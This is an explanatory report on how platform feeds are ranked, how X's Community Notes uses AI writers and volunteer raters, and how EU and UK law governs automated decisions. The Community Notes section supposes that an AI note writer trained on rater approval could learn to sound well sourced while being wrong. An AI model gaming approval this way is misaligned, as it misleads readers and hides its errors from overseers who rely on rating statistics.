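Tweets selected by the algorithm expressed more anger than those in the chronological feed (0.47 standard deviations, or SD) and more hostility towards the reader's political opponents or allies (0.24 SD). They also left readers feeling worse about their political opponents (0.17 SD). Participants liked the algorithm's selection slightly better overall (0.06 SD), but liked its political tweets less (0.18 SD). Twitter's tests had found that people spent more time on the platform with the algorithmic feed, so more time did not mean that people valued the political posts they saw.

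Researchers surveyed 715 X users about their personal values and compared the answers with their feeds. X was more likely to amplify posts into For You when they conflicted with a user's values than when they matched them, according to Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026). People often reply because they disagree, and the ranking formula counts the reply as interest.

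One alternative to ranking by engagement is to rank by what people say they want to see. Milli and colleagues simulated this by taking the roughly twenty tweets each person had rated and keeping the ten they most wanted to see. The resulting feed was less angry and less partisan, but almost entirely because it contained fewer tweets from the reader's political opponents, and hostility towards those opponents hardly fell. When the researchers broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets, hostility fell substantially without people getting more tweets from their own side. The simulation can't show how such a feed would work on a whole platform, because it had only about twenty tweets per person to choose from, and half of those had already been picked for engagement. The participants were also younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general.

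Stated preferences can mislead too. Someone may say in a survey that they want documentaries and then happily watch comedy every evening. Platforms also have far more data on clicks than on survey answers, which is one reason they still rank mostly by engagement.

### Whether ranking changes political views

Milli and colleagues measured people's reactions to individual tweets, and those reactions may fade by the next day. Three field experiments changed people's feeds for longer, and their results seem at first to conflict.

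In the oldest experiment, run with Meta on Facebook and Instagram around the 2020 US election, Guess and colleagues (2023) gave some users a chronological feed for three months. These users spent less time on the platforms and saw different political content, but their political attitudes and polarization did not detectably change.

*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment conducted on X in the summer of 2023 without the company's help. The researchers randomly assigned American users to the algorithmic or the chronological feed and paid them to stay on it. Some participants had previously used the algorithmic feed and others the chronological one, so the researchers could measure the effects of switching the algorithm on as well as off.

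During the 2024 US election campaign, Piccardi and colleagues (2025, *Science*) used a browser extension to reorder the feeds that X's algorithm produced. The extension used a language model to find posts that expressed hostility to the other party or anti-democratic attitudes, and moved them up or down.

| Experiment | Participants and duration | Change to the feed | Main political result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
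| Guess and colleagues | About 23,000 on Facebook and 21,000 on Instagram, three months | Algorithm off | No detectable effect |
| Gauthier and colleagues | 4,965 on X, seven weeks | Algorithm on or off | More conservative views when switched on, no effect when switched off |
| Piccardi and colleagues | About 1,250 on X, ten days | Hostile political posts moved up or down | Feelings about the other party changed by about 2 points out of 100 |

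The first two experiments both found that switching the algorithm off did not change people's politics. Only Gauthier and colleagues also tested switching it on, which moved an overall index of political attitudes 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.21). For example, the share of people who considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable rose by 5.5 percentage points. Republicans and independents seem to have accounted for the change, while Democrats' views hardly moved.

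The researchers attribute the asymmetry to changes in which accounts people follow. Those who switched to the algorithmic feed saw more posts by conservative activists and began to follow some of them. Someone who later returns to a chronological feed still follows those accounts and sees their posts. By the end of the experiment, the chronological feeds of people who had switched the algorithm on contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than those of people who had not.

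This explanation is plausible but not proven. People who used the chronological feed before the experiment had changed the default to get it, and they may react to new content differently than people who never did. The researchers adjusted for age, education and similar traits, but could not rule out a difference in personality. If the explanation is right, a chronological option helps users less than it appears to, because it doesn't remove the accounts the algorithm has already led them to follow.

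The results also depend on the platform. X's algorithm favoured conservative posts in 2023, but another company's algorithm might favour neither side. Musk's ownership of X does not fully explain this lean. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025) describes an experiment that Twitter's own team ran on about 2 million users before he bought the company. It found that the algorithm amplified right-leaning politicians and news sources more than left-leaning ones.

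The experiments' results still differ on affective polarization, which is dislike of the other party and its supporters. Piccardi and colleagues changed it in ten days, while the two longer experiments did not. The most likely reason is that Piccardi and colleagues changed only how hostile posts were ranked. Switching to a chronological feed changes many things at once, and some of the effects may cancel out. On X, it also raised the share of posts from news organisations from 11% to 27%. The 2-point change that Piccardi and colleagues found is small for any one person, and ten days is too short to show whether it lasts. But their experiment shows that a company could reduce hostility by changing how it ranks political posts, without removing any of them.

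### Who chooses what the feed is for

One reply is that some ranking is unavoidable. If a user follows 300 accounts that each post five times a day, those accounts produce 1,500 posts a day, while the average X user sees 20 to 30 a day in the feed, according to Social Media Today. A chronological feed also ranks posts, by recency, so this user would see whatever arrived just before they opened the app. People who post constantly can exploit this, because an account that posts fifty times a day would take up ten times as much of the feed as one that posts five times.

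Defenders of personalised feeds add that users like them. In Gauthier and colleagues' sample, 76% were using the algorithmic feed before the experiment and 24% the chronological one, but this is weak evidence of a preference because the algorithmic feed was the default. People's behaviour after switching is more informative. Moving to the algorithmic feed increased engagement by 0.14 standard deviations. Among people moved from the algorithmic feed to the chronological one, 79% said they used X at least as much as before, compared with 81% of those who stayed on the algorithmic feed, a difference that could be due to chance. Most people who used the personalised feed could apparently manage without it, though they may have enjoyed X less.

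The better question about autonomy is who sets the feed's objective. At present the company does, and users influence the ranking mostly through their behaviour, which the model uses to infer their preferences. Users can get more control in several ways, but each requires some effort from them.

A chronological feed is the simplest option, and a substantial minority will choose one when it is a tab at the top of the screen, as 24% did on X. Users of a chronological feed give up discovery and some entertainment. Entertainment accounts made up 42% of posts in the chronological feeds and 52% in the algorithmic ones. X has since made For You the default for all users.

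Topic controls and buttons such as "not interested" let users correct a personalised feed without giving it up. The Knight First Amendment Institute noted that negative feedback had a high weight in Twitter's 2023 formula, so users could improve their feeds by spending a little time on it. But Milli and colleagues say that platforms rarely observe such signals, which suggests that few people use these controls. The controls also don't change what the ranking optimises for. Someone who asks for less politics will get fewer political posts, but the company's weights still determine which ones.

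Bluesky, a smaller network, goes further and lets outside developers build feeds. One feed might show only posts about birds, and another might rank posts by how many of the user's friends liked them. Users can keep several feeds and switch between them, so they can choose an objective without writing code. But they have to find a good feed and trust whoever runs it. The operator can see which accounts read the feed and, if a volunteer, may stop paying for the server. Developers have made tens of thousands of these feeds, but that number doesn't show how many people use feeds other than the standard ones.

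On platforms that don't offer such a choice, an outside service can rerank the feed in the user's browser. The Stanford team behind the study of values has built an extension that reranks feeds by the values a user states, although the study's first author, Ziv Epstein, warns that it could produce feeds that only echo people's tastes. An extension like this doesn't work in the phone app, and it has to read everything in the feed. The experiment by Gauthier and colleagues gives a rough idea of the demand. They offered participants extra money to install an extension that recorded their feeds, and 13% of those who completed the first survey (784 of 6,043) ran it. People might be keener to install an extension that improved their feed, but they would not usually be paid to do so.

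The options that give users the most control will probably attract the fewest people, and default settings will continue to determine what most people see. A company that wanted to respect users' wishes could ask everyone once, when they join, how they want their feed ranked, and display the choices equally prominently.

### Court rulings and addictive design

Letting users choose their feed is of little use if the app doesn't save their choice. Bits of Freedom, a Dutch digital rights group, sued Meta over this in 2025. EU law requires very large platforms to offer a feed that doesn't rely on profiling, and Facebook and Instagram had one. But it was hard to find, and the apps switched back to the personalised feed after users closed them. Bits of Freedom also complained that people who chose the non-profiled feed on Instagram lost direct access to their messages.

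The Amsterdam District Court ruled for Bits of Freedom on 2 October 2025, a few weeks before a Dutch general election. It found that Meta's design interfered with users' freedom to choose, and ordered Meta to make the option easy to find and to keep users' choices when they reopened the apps. Meta faced a penalty of €100,000 a day, up to €5 million, if it did not comply. The ruling covered users in the Netherlands and came from a fast procedure for urgent cases. Meta appealed.

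The order protected users who had opted out of a personalised feed, but Meta could still personalise the feeds of everyone else, including people who never looked at the settings.

Regulators have also begun to look at features that keep people scrolling regardless of how posts are ranked. In February 2026 the European Commission published a preliminary finding that TikTok's addictive design broke EU law. It named infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and the highly personalised feed, and said TikTok had not properly assessed how these could harm users, including children. The Commission suggested effective screen-time breaks and changes to the feed. TikTok rejected the finding.

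In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in a case brought by a young woman who said she had become addicted to their platforms as a child. The verdict concerned one person, and it is hard to separate the effect of an app's design from everything else in a teenager's life. The field experiments on ranking don't help much with that, because they studied adults for weeks or months and mainly measured their politics. Gauthier and colleagues did ask about life satisfaction and found no significant change from switching the algorithm on or off. But both of their groups could scroll their feed for as long as they liked, so the experiment didn't test the effect of a feed that ends.

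## Community Notes, where AI can write, people rate and an algorithm publishes

Community Notes is a system on X for adding short corrections or explanations beneath misleading posts. Volunteers and AI systems write notes, other volunteers rate them, and an algorithm publishes a note if raters who usually disagree with each other find it helpful. This divides the power to decide, whereas the company stays in charge of post removal and feed ranking. No employee or single model judges the post, but X still designs the algorithm, and its own AI now writes about half of the notes that users see.

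### From a proposal to a published note

The programme began in January 2021 as a pilot called Birdwatch. A note now goes through these steps:

1. A user asks for a note on a post, or a contributor comes across the post and decides that it needs one.
2. A contributor or an AI system writes a note, usually with a link to a source.
3. Other contributors rate the note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful, and can give reasons, such as biased language.
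4. The algorithm combines the ratings and classes the note as helpful, not helpful or in need of more ratings.
5. X shows the helpful notes to everyone. Only contributors see the rest.

New contributors start by rating notes and can write their own only after their ratings have matched the final outcomes often enough.

### How the algorithm finds agreement

Each note gets a helpfulness score from a model that tries to predict every rating. Li, De and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, give its formula:

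predicted rating = overall mean + rater intercept + note intercept + rater factor × note factor

- The overall mean is how favourably contributors rate notes in general.
- The rater intercept is how generous this rater is compared with others.
- The rater factor is the rater's viewpoint, and the note factor is how strongly the note appeals to one viewpoint over the other. Their product is positive when the two match and negative when they clash.
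- The note intercept is the approval left over once the other terms have explained as much as they can. This is the helpfulness score.

Nobody tells the algorithm what raters believe. It works out their viewpoints from which notes they have liked in the past.

Suppose 100 people rate two notes. Eighty have a rater factor of 1 and the other twenty have −1. A helpful rating counts as 1 and an unhelpful one as 0, the overall mean is 0.3, and all the raters are equally generous.

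| | Note A | Note B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Helpful ratings from the 80 | 80 | 64 |
| Helpful ratings from the 20 | 0 | 16 |
| Total helpful ratings | 80 | 80 |
| Note factor | 0.5 | 0 |
| Note intercept | 0.2 | 0.5 |

For note A, the formula gives 0.3 + 0.2 + 0.5 = 1 for the larger group and 0.3 + 0.2 − 0.5 = 0 for the smaller one, which matches how they voted. For note B, it gives 0.3 + 0.5 = 0.8 for both groups. The notes would tie in a simple vote, but note B has a much higher score because its support doesn't depend on viewpoint.

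The programme's early documentation set the basic threshold at a note intercept of 0.40, which note B would pass and note A would not. X has since revised the algorithm, and the score is not the only test. R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes* describes a filter that holds back notes whose early ratings split sharply between the two sides, even if most raters liked them. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026), a paper by X's own team, reports that in practice a note also needs about ten ratings before X publishes it.

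This design makes it hard for one side to get a note published, but may make it easier to get one removed. Columbia Journalism Review describes a note that refuted a claim about Jacqueline Kennedy and earned helpful status in about three hours. The account behind the claim then asked its more than 160,000 Telegram subscribers to rate the note as unhelpful, and the note lost its status about a day later. The timing doesn't prove that the subscribers caused this, but researchers found at least twenty similar appeals by that Telegram channel and one other.

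### What AI writers may do

X admitted the first AI writer on 2 September 2025. Anyone with a verified email address and phone number can build one. AI writers choose posts from lists that X compiles from users' requests and other signs of doubt, such as someone asking X's chatbot, Grok, whether a post is true. AI writers can propose notes only on posts they class as misleading, and they cannot rate notes. Contributors can see when an AI wrote a note.

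A new AI writer first has to pass automated checks on 50 notes. For example, at least 95% of them must contain working links. After that, the number of notes it can submit each day depends on its score. X calculates the score by subtracting the number of notes that raters found unhelpful from the number published, then dividing by the number that got enough ratings to count. If 100 notes count, and 14 are published and 4 are found unhelpful, the writer scores 10% and can submit 50 notes a day. A score of 20% raises the limit to 500.

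Li and colleagues, several of whom work on Community Notes at X, argue that people should continue to rate notes because trust in the system comes from who evaluates them, regardless of who writes them. They also warn that AI could write persuasive notes that are wrong, human writers could lose motivation, notes could start to sound the same, and raters could have more notes than they can handle.

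Persuasive but wrong notes are the most serious of these, because raters reward what seems helpful and may not check whether it is true. X's AI writer uses a version of Grok trained on what people found helpful. If that training taught it to sound well sourced even when it was wrong, its publication rate would rise and nobody would see a problem in the statistics. Only independent checks of published notes could reveal the errors. In one such check, cited by Miller and colleagues, Allen and colleagues (2024) found that 97% of the notes they examined on Covid-19 vaccines were entirely accurate, but that was before AI writers existed.

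To reduce the burden on volunteer raters, X's AI writer drafts several notes, discards those that other models predict will fail, and withdraws a submitted note if early ratings look bad, sometimes after only three ratings. Software can therefore drop a note before people have finished rating it, although only people's ratings can get one published.

A newer feature gives AI a larger role. Since February 2026, when a contributor requests a note, an AI also drafts one, and contributors improve it through ratings and suggestions. Engadget's *X's latest Community Notes experiment allows AI to write the first draft* (2026) quotes X as saying that the system decides whether each new version is "a meaningful improvement". Raters still determine whether the note appears.

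### How well AI-written notes do

The R Street Institute, an American think tank, analysed X's public data from September 2025 to March 2026, which included 31,464 notes by AI writers.

| | AI-written notes | Human-written notes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Published | 18.0% | 8.9% |
| Rated not helpful | 2.3% | 4.1% |
| Still in need of ratings | 71.5% | 79.5% |
| Published, out of notes with a verdict | 88.8% | 68.5% |
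| Median time to a verdict | 6.0 hours | 6.3 hours |

The AI writers' lead is large, and it held for political notes too (15.8% of AI notes published, against 5.7% of human notes). But the two groups don't write about the same posts. AI writers work from lists of posts that users have already questioned, while people also write notes on cryptocurrency spam and on posts they consider accurate. *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (Li and Bakker, 2026) reports a field test of a single AI writer, which had a more modest 13% of its notes published, still a higher rate than 85% of human writers had. It submitted its notes later than people did, so fewer people rated them.

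Raters' most common complaint about unhelpful AI notes was that the post didn't need a note. They gave this reason in 51% of their "not helpful" ratings of AI notes, compared with 42% for human notes. One AI writer correctly identified where a meme character came from but missed that the post was a joke. A rater can spot this kind of mistake in seconds, which illustrates why people should keep the final decision.

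AI's share of Community Notes has grown quickly. In the first months, eight AI accounts wrote 5% to 10% of the notes visible each day, according to Columbia Journalism Review. By May 2026, eight AI contributors were writing 50.3% of visible notes, according to the news site Indicator, which complained that power had passed to "a tiny group of hobbyists and researchers". But Miller and colleagues later revealed that the largest AI writer, the Community Writer, belongs to X and runs several accounts. In June 2026 it wrote 41% of proposed notes and 52% of published ones.

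X's team says AI has added to human work, since 42% of posts with a published note had no human proposal. The number of notes published each day rose by 86% in the year after AI writers arrived. But if the Community Writer's share was the same in September as in June, everyone else published at least 11% fewer notes than people had published before. Some human writers may be giving up, or AI may be reaching the same posts first. Indicator also reports that the number of active writers fell by 8.4%, but the community was already shrinking in 2025, and AI writers were around for only the last four months of that year.

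Keith Coleman, who runs the programme at X, told Indicator that the growing number of AI notes on display shows that people value them. The Community Writer uses the same public interface as outside developers and must meet the same quotas. X also publishes its algorithm and the ratings, which let outsiders produce most of the figures above.

Raters can judge only the notes that get written, just as investigators see only the claims that a fraud score picks. There is no evidence that the Community Writer systematically overlooks certain topics or accounts. Human contributors can write about any post and are the main protection against such gaps, so it would be a serious loss if they stopped writing.

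### Notes that come late or never

Notes seem to work well once they appear. Miller and colleagues cite two studies of their effects. Slaughter and colleagues (2025) found that reposts fell by 46% after a note was attached. Chuai and colleagues (2024) found that notes reduced the spread of misleading posts by 62% on average and made users more likely to delete their misleading posts.

Timing limits how much this helps. Suppose a false post would get 1,000 reposts without a note, and 700 of them come before the note appears. Cutting the other 300 by 46% prevents 138 reposts, or about 14% of the total. The six-hour median in R Street's data counts only the time after someone submits the note, and a tenth of the notes that got a verdict took nearly two days to get it. AI can shorten the time before someone writes a note. In June, the Community Writer proposed its note first on 60% of the posts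 where both it and another writer had proposed notes that were not later deleted.

Most notes stay undecided. Of the undecided notes in June 2026, 54% had fewer than ten ratings, so they had almost no chance of appearing. R Street estimates that if all 7,040 of the AI notes that were short of ratings had received enough, X would have published about 6,200 more. That is probably too optimistic, because it assumes that the neglected notes are as good as the rated ones. Some are on posts that few people see, and contributors may skip notes they find unhelpful.

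Adding more raters would not get an accurate note published if one side refuses to accept it. De la Fuente, Doctor and Hohlfeld (2025) argue in *The trust-consensus paradox* that this is why the system struggles with polarising topics. Renée DiResta, who has studied election rumours over several cycles, built an AI writer for the 2026 American midterms. She reports in *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* that even an accurate, neutrally worded correction may not get published.

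NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, examined 189 posts on X that spread false claims about those midterms. Only 13 had a note, according to International Business Times UK's *Elon Musk's X 'Failed' to Flag 93% of False US Midterm Claims* (2026). One post presented a court-ordered extension of voting hours in Dallas County as proof of fraud. It stayed up for seven months without a note and got more than 270,000 views. Musk's account promoted four of the false claims, also without a note.

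NewsGuard chose posts that matched claims it had already debunked, so the 93% doesn't describe false posts in general. It also doesn't show whether nobody had written a note or raters had failed to agree on one. More AI writers could fix a shortage of notes but not a lack of agreement among raters. X could lower the threshold for agreement, but it would then publish more notes that one side considers unfair and lose some of the trust that makes the notes persuasive. Waiting for agreement is a poor safeguard against false claims about how to vote, because people may act on them within days.

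### Meta's version

Meta announced on 7 January 2025 that it would end its third-party fact-checking programme in the United States and introduce its own community notes. Under the old system, outside organisations investigated claims, and their findings could lead to a label on a post. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said the programme had led to "too much censorship", a claim fact-checkers vehemently reject, according to The Straits Times' *X Community Notes ‘failed’ to flag US election falsehoods, study says*.

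De la Fuente and colleagues report that the new system uses X's open-source algorithm. Meta's *Community Notes* says that contributors must submit ten ratings before their ratings count, and that a note needs a link to a source. It describes human contributors and mentions no AI writers. A published note does not reduce the post's reach. The post's author can ask for different contributors to rate the note, which stays up during the review. This is a better appeal than many banned users get from Meta, since new people review the case and can reverse the result.

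In September 2026, Meta said it was starting to test Community Notes in 16 Latin American countries, where fact-checking continues for now. The Oversight Board's *Assessing Meta's Plans to Expand Community Notes* had advised against introducing it in countries with repressive governments, armed conflict or organised disinformation networks. The Board also warned about the single rater factor, which can represent only one kind of disagreement. In a country divided by both party and religion, a false note about a religious minority could win support from both parties and look like a consensus.

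In its opinion, the Board expresses "serious doubts" about how well community notes can deal with harmful misinformation, but says that Meta did not ask it to compare them with fact-checking. The Straits Times goes further, reporting that the Board considered notes an inadequate replacement for fact-checking. Meta gave the Board only some high-level figures, in confidence, so the Board could not analyse how well the American programme worked. Meta says it plans to publish data similar to X's.

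Community Notes also depend on the professional fact-checkers they are replacing at Meta. R Street found that AI writers on X often cite Reuters, AFP Fact Check, Snopes and PolitiFact. If Meta stops paying fact-checkers, there may be fewer investigations of new rumours for people and AI writers to cite. The European Fact-Checking Standards Network has proposed a "fast lane" that could publish fact-checkers' notes automatically or give their votes more weight. That would get corrections out sooner, but it would also bring back the central judges whom many users distrust. Meta could instead pay fact-checkers to write notes and let all users rate them.

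## European and British rules on automated decisions

European law gives people rights when an agency refuses them a benefit or a company bans their account, though no European law sets how many raters must agree before a community note appears on X or Meta's platforms. Ilse and Pavel, two invented people, both live in the EU. Ilse applies for housing benefit, and the agency's software rejects her application. Pavel sells restored furniture through an Instagram account, and Meta bans it.

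### Article 22 and the refused claim

Ilse's main protection is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. It gives people a "right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), which lawyers usually call SCHUFA, the EU's highest court (the CJEU) split this into three conditions: there must be a decision, it must rest solely on automated processing, and its effects must be serious enough. A refused benefit has a legal effect, so the difficult question for Ilse is usually whether a person took part in the decision. Article 22 covers fixed rules as well as trained models, so it would have applied to a European Robodebt.

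Despite the word "right", Ilse doesn't have to object before Article 22 protects her. The CJEU reads it as a prohibition in principle, which means the agency needs one of three exceptions before it lets software decide:

- The decision is necessary for a contract with the person.
- EU or national law authorises it and lays down suitable safeguards.
- The person has explicitly consented.

Benefit agencies will normally need the second exception, since a benefit is not a contract and people who need rent money can't freely refuse consent. A parliament can therefore let software refuse benefits, provided the law contains safeguards. Article 22 states a right to human intervention only for the other two exceptions, but the CJEU held that a national law must provide it too. Ilse must be able to give her side, challenge the result and have a person intervene. The law must also require the agency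 to use sound statistical methods, correct inaccurate data and prevent discrimination.

The rules are stricter for sensitive data. If Ilse were claiming a disability benefit, software could use her medical details to decide the claim only with her explicit consent or under a law that serves a substantial public interest.

### When a score counts as the decision

SCHUFA is a German company that estimates how likely people are to repay their debts. A lender refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA, and she asked SCHUFA what data it held on her. SCHUFA told her her score and described its method in broad terms, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It also argued that its customers made the decisions about contracts and that it made none itself.

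The CJEU rejected that argument. The German court had found that banks refused a loan in almost all cases when the score was low, so the CJEU held that the score played a determining role and was itself a decision under Article 22. If the CJEU had accepted the argument, neither company would have owed the woman an explanation she could use. SCHUFA would have said that it had made no decision, and the bank generally wouldn't have known how SCHUFA calculated the score. Verfassungsblog (2023), a blog on constitutional law, points out that the ruling depends on the German court's factual finding about what banks did with low scores.

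Whether a benefit agency's risk score is a decision will likewise depend on what officials do with it. If Ilse's agency bought scores from a contractor and officials refused 97 of every 100 claims that scored above 0.8, the score would probably count as a decision. The ruling is harder to apply to a score that only selects claims for checking. Most of the claims selected for the British reviews turned out to be correct, so selection did not determine who got paid, but the selected claimants had to find old payslips. A claimant could argue that this burden is serious enough to make selection a decision in itself, and the argument would be stronger if the agency withheld payment during the check.

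It is also unclear how far the ruling covers a score that the agency produces itself. The CJEU was worried about a gap between two organisations, whereas an agency with its own model holds all the information itself. But the agency could evade Article 22 just as easily by calling its score mere preparation, so there is a good case for applying the same test.

### What an explanation has to contain

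A second credit case settled what people can learn about an automated decision. An Austrian phone company refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because of an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The CJEU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a press release on the judgment, says that the company had to describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, clearly enough for the customer to understand which of their data it had used and how. Handing over the algorithm isn't enough, because hardly anyone could understand it. The CJEU suggested telling people how much different data would have changed the result.

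For Ilse, a useful explanation might be that the agency recorded her income as €1,450 a month and would have approved her claim at €1,400. She could then see that the figure included a job she had left in March. Robodebt's letters gave people no such explanation, and neither does a notice that says only that a claim "did not meet the criteria".

An organisation that wants to protect a trade secret must show the disputed information to the regulator or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. A national law can't set a general rule that exempts trade secrets from disclosure. Agencies more often say that openness would help fraudsters. The law gives them more scope to withhold information on this ground, because Article 23 of the GDPR lets governments restrict people's rights by law to protect interests that include social security. Such a restriction must be necessary and proportionate.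 Preventing fraud could justify hiding the threshold of a fraud model, but it is hard to see how it could justify hiding the income figure that led the agency to refuse Ilse.

### What the AI Act adds for benefits

The EU's AI Act regulates systems according to their risk. Annex III, its list of high-risk uses, includes systems that public authorities use to evaluate eligibility for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. The Act does not cover software that only follows rules written by people. Ilse would have rights under both the Act and the GDPR if her agency used a trained model to assess her claim, but only under the GDPR if it used a fixed formula.

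Fraud scores are a borderline case under the Act's high-risk rules. The Act exempts some systems that only prepare for a decision or perform a narrow procedural task, but not those that profile people, as fraud models generally do. An agency could still argue that choosing which claims to check is not evaluating eligibility. This defence would be weak for a model like Amsterdam's, because that model looked for signs that applicants might not qualify.

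Article 14 of the Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, disregard or override the output, and stop the system. A separate article requires the agency to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. Article 14 does not require anyone to look at every claim, so an agency could comply by monitoring results and stepping in when something looks wrong, without anyone reviewing Ilse's case.

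Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation when a decision based on a high-risk system's output seriously affects them. Ilse could ask what part the AI played and what the main elements of the decision were. The right applies even if an official made the final decision, so it covers cases that Article 22 of the GDPR does not.

A claimant will have to wait for most of these protections because the EU has postponed the duties for systems in Annex III to 2 December 2027 (Barczentewicz, 2026, *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee*). It adopted the change on 29 June 2026, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules*. Supporters of the delay said the technical standards that companies needed were not ready. Article 86 is in a different chapter from the main duties, but it depends on the rules that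 classify a system as high-risk, so a claimant who relied on it before December 2027 would probably fail. The original Act also gave public authorities until August 2030 to make older systems comply.

### What a banned user can demand

The AI Act does little for Pavel, because Annex III doesn't list content moderation or the ranking of feeds. The Digital Services Act (DSA) gives him more specific rights than Ilse has, and he can use them in this order:

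1. **Reasons.** Meta must tell him what it restricted, on what facts and under which law or rule. It must also disclose whether software found the violation or made the decision. The duty covers demotions as well as bans, but not deceptive bulk advertising.
2. **A complaint.** He has at least six months to complain to Meta free of charge. Qualified staff must supervise the decision on his complaint, and Meta may not decide it solely by automated means.
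3. **An outside opinion.** He can take the dispute to a body that a national regulator has certified. This costs him little or nothing, and Meta normally pays. Meta must cooperate in good faith, but the result does not bind it.
4. **A court.** He can sue at any point.

The DSA lets software ban Pavel and requires human involvement only if he complains, which suits a platform that removes millions of fake accounts a day. Small companies are exempt from the rules on complaint handling and out-of-court dispute settlement.

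The GDPR may help Pavel too. In July 2024 the Amsterdam District Court ruled in favour of the man who had sued X for mistakenly restricting his account. The court found that X had not given him proper reasons, and it treated the hidden restriction as an automated decision under Article 22, partly because he used the account for work. Pavel could make the same argument because he earns his living through Instagram. Someone who lost an account with a few holiday photos would find it harder to show a significant effect.

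The DSA also gives rights to users who haven't broken any rules. Platforms must explain the main criteria that determine what their feeds recommend, and any options for changing them. They don't have to publish the exact weights, though X has done so. Platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU must also offer a feed that isn't based on profiling, a duty that Bits of Freedom enforced against Meta.

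### How the platform rights work in practice

The 43% share of fully automated decisions in the EU's Transparency Database is a poor guide to how often software alone bans people like Pavel, because marketplaces supply most of the entries. Companies also classify their own decisions as fully automated, partially automated or not automated, and "partially" can describe anything from a careful investigation that began with a software alert to a moderator approving a removal in two seconds. Two companies that work in the same way could therefore report very different shares. Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci studied 353 million entries from eight large social media platforms in the database's first 100 days. They found that a remarkable fraction were inconsistent, and that X's were the worst. Regulators would learn more from inspecting a random sample of decisions at each company than from counting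 the entries.

Users challenged 165 million platform decisions in two years, and platforms reversed almost 50 million of them, or about 30%, according to the European Commission. Platforms probably get a much smaller share of all their decisions wrong, because people who have done nothing wrong are presumably more likely to complain.

Suppose a platform removes 1,000 posts, 100 of them by mistake. Half of the 100 wronged users complain, and so do 5% of the other 900, making 95 complaints. If the platform judges them all correctly, it reverses 50 removals. Its reversal rate is then 53%, although only 10% of its removals were mistakes. The other 50 mistakes remain in place because the users affected didn't complain.

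Outside dispute bodies reverse platforms' decisions more often. According to the Commission, they overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the cases they closed about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok in the first half of 2025. Appeals Centre Europe, a dispute body in Dublin, reported overturning the platform's decision in more than three-quarters of its first 1,500 or so rulings.

These cases are even less typical than internal complaints, because most users have never heard of such bodies and only determined ones use them. The Appeals Centre also rules for the user by default when a platform doesn't supply the disputed post. If it made 1,000 rulings, 500 of them defaults, and found the platform wrong in 260 of the other 500, it would report a reversal rate of 76%, but the rate among the cases it had examined would be 52%. A default shows that the platform failed to cooperate, which is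 itself a problem, but it doesn't show that the post was harmless. Users can also choose among the bodies, so one that often sides with users may attract more cases. Even so, if experts who look closely at a few hundred posts disagree with the platform about half the time, the platform's own complaint process is missing many mistakes.

The Commission has found one likely reason at Meta. In October 2025 it preliminarily found that Facebook's and Instagram's appeals did not appear to let users explain their case or add evidence. Under the DSA, a platform must reverse a decision when a complaint gives sufficient grounds, but users can't benefit from this if the appeal form doesn't let them give those grounds. Pavel might have proof that a hacker posted the material that got him banned, and no way to attach it. South Africa's closed appeals have the same fault. Meta disputed the finding. The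 Commission could fine Meta up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover if it confirms the finding.

### The British change

When the UK left the EU, it kept the GDPR, including Article 22. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced that article with a more permissive one, which took effect on 5 February 2026.

| | EU | UK |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Serious decisions by software alone | Forbidden unless a law, a contract or explicit consent allows them | Generally allowed, if the organisation has a lawful basis for using the data |
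| Decisions that use sensitive data, such as health | Need explicit consent or a law serving a substantial public interest | Still restricted in a similar way |
| What the person can demand | Information, human intervention, a chance to comment and to contest the decision | The same |
| Decisions with real human involvement | Outside the rule | Outside the rule |

The change would affect Ilse less than Pavel if they lived in Britain. A 1998 law already allows computers to make social security decisions there, so the benefits department did not need the new freedom. Many disability claims also involve health data, which remain restricted. But a company that bans accounts automatically used to need either the user's explicit consent or a contract that made automation necessary. It can now rely on its own legitimate interests, unless the user's interests outweigh them.

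British users still have the safeguards, which may matter more than the general ban did. Most people refused by software want a person to review their case, and both systems give them that. But British users lose protection that applies without any action on their part. An EU agency that automates decisions without a legal basis is breaking the law even if nobody complains, while many of the British safeguards help only people who know about them and have the energy to use them, and someone who has just lost their rent money may lack both.

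Losing the protections of the EU's Digital Services Act would affect Pavel more, because Britain's Online Safety Act 2023 requires platforms to have complaints procedures but has not given users outside dispute bodies like those in the EU.

### The proposal to amend Article 22

The European Commission proposed changes to Article 22 in November 2025, as part of its Digital Omnibus package. The proposal dropped the words "right not to be subject" and instead allowed a serious decision to be fully automated only where one of the three exceptions applied. AK Europa (2026), which represents Austria's Chamber of Labour in Brussels, accused the Commission of moving away from the general ban. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, also objected that the rule would no longer be written as a ban with limited exceptions.

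This criticism is somewhat overstated, because a rule that allows something "only where" certain conditions hold still forbids it in all other cases. But the wording could influence later judgments. The EU's data protection authorities wanted language that clearly kept the prohibition in principle, according to *EDPB and EDPS publish Joint Opinion on the Digital Omnibus Proposal*, a summary of their opinion by the law firm Cuatrecasas.

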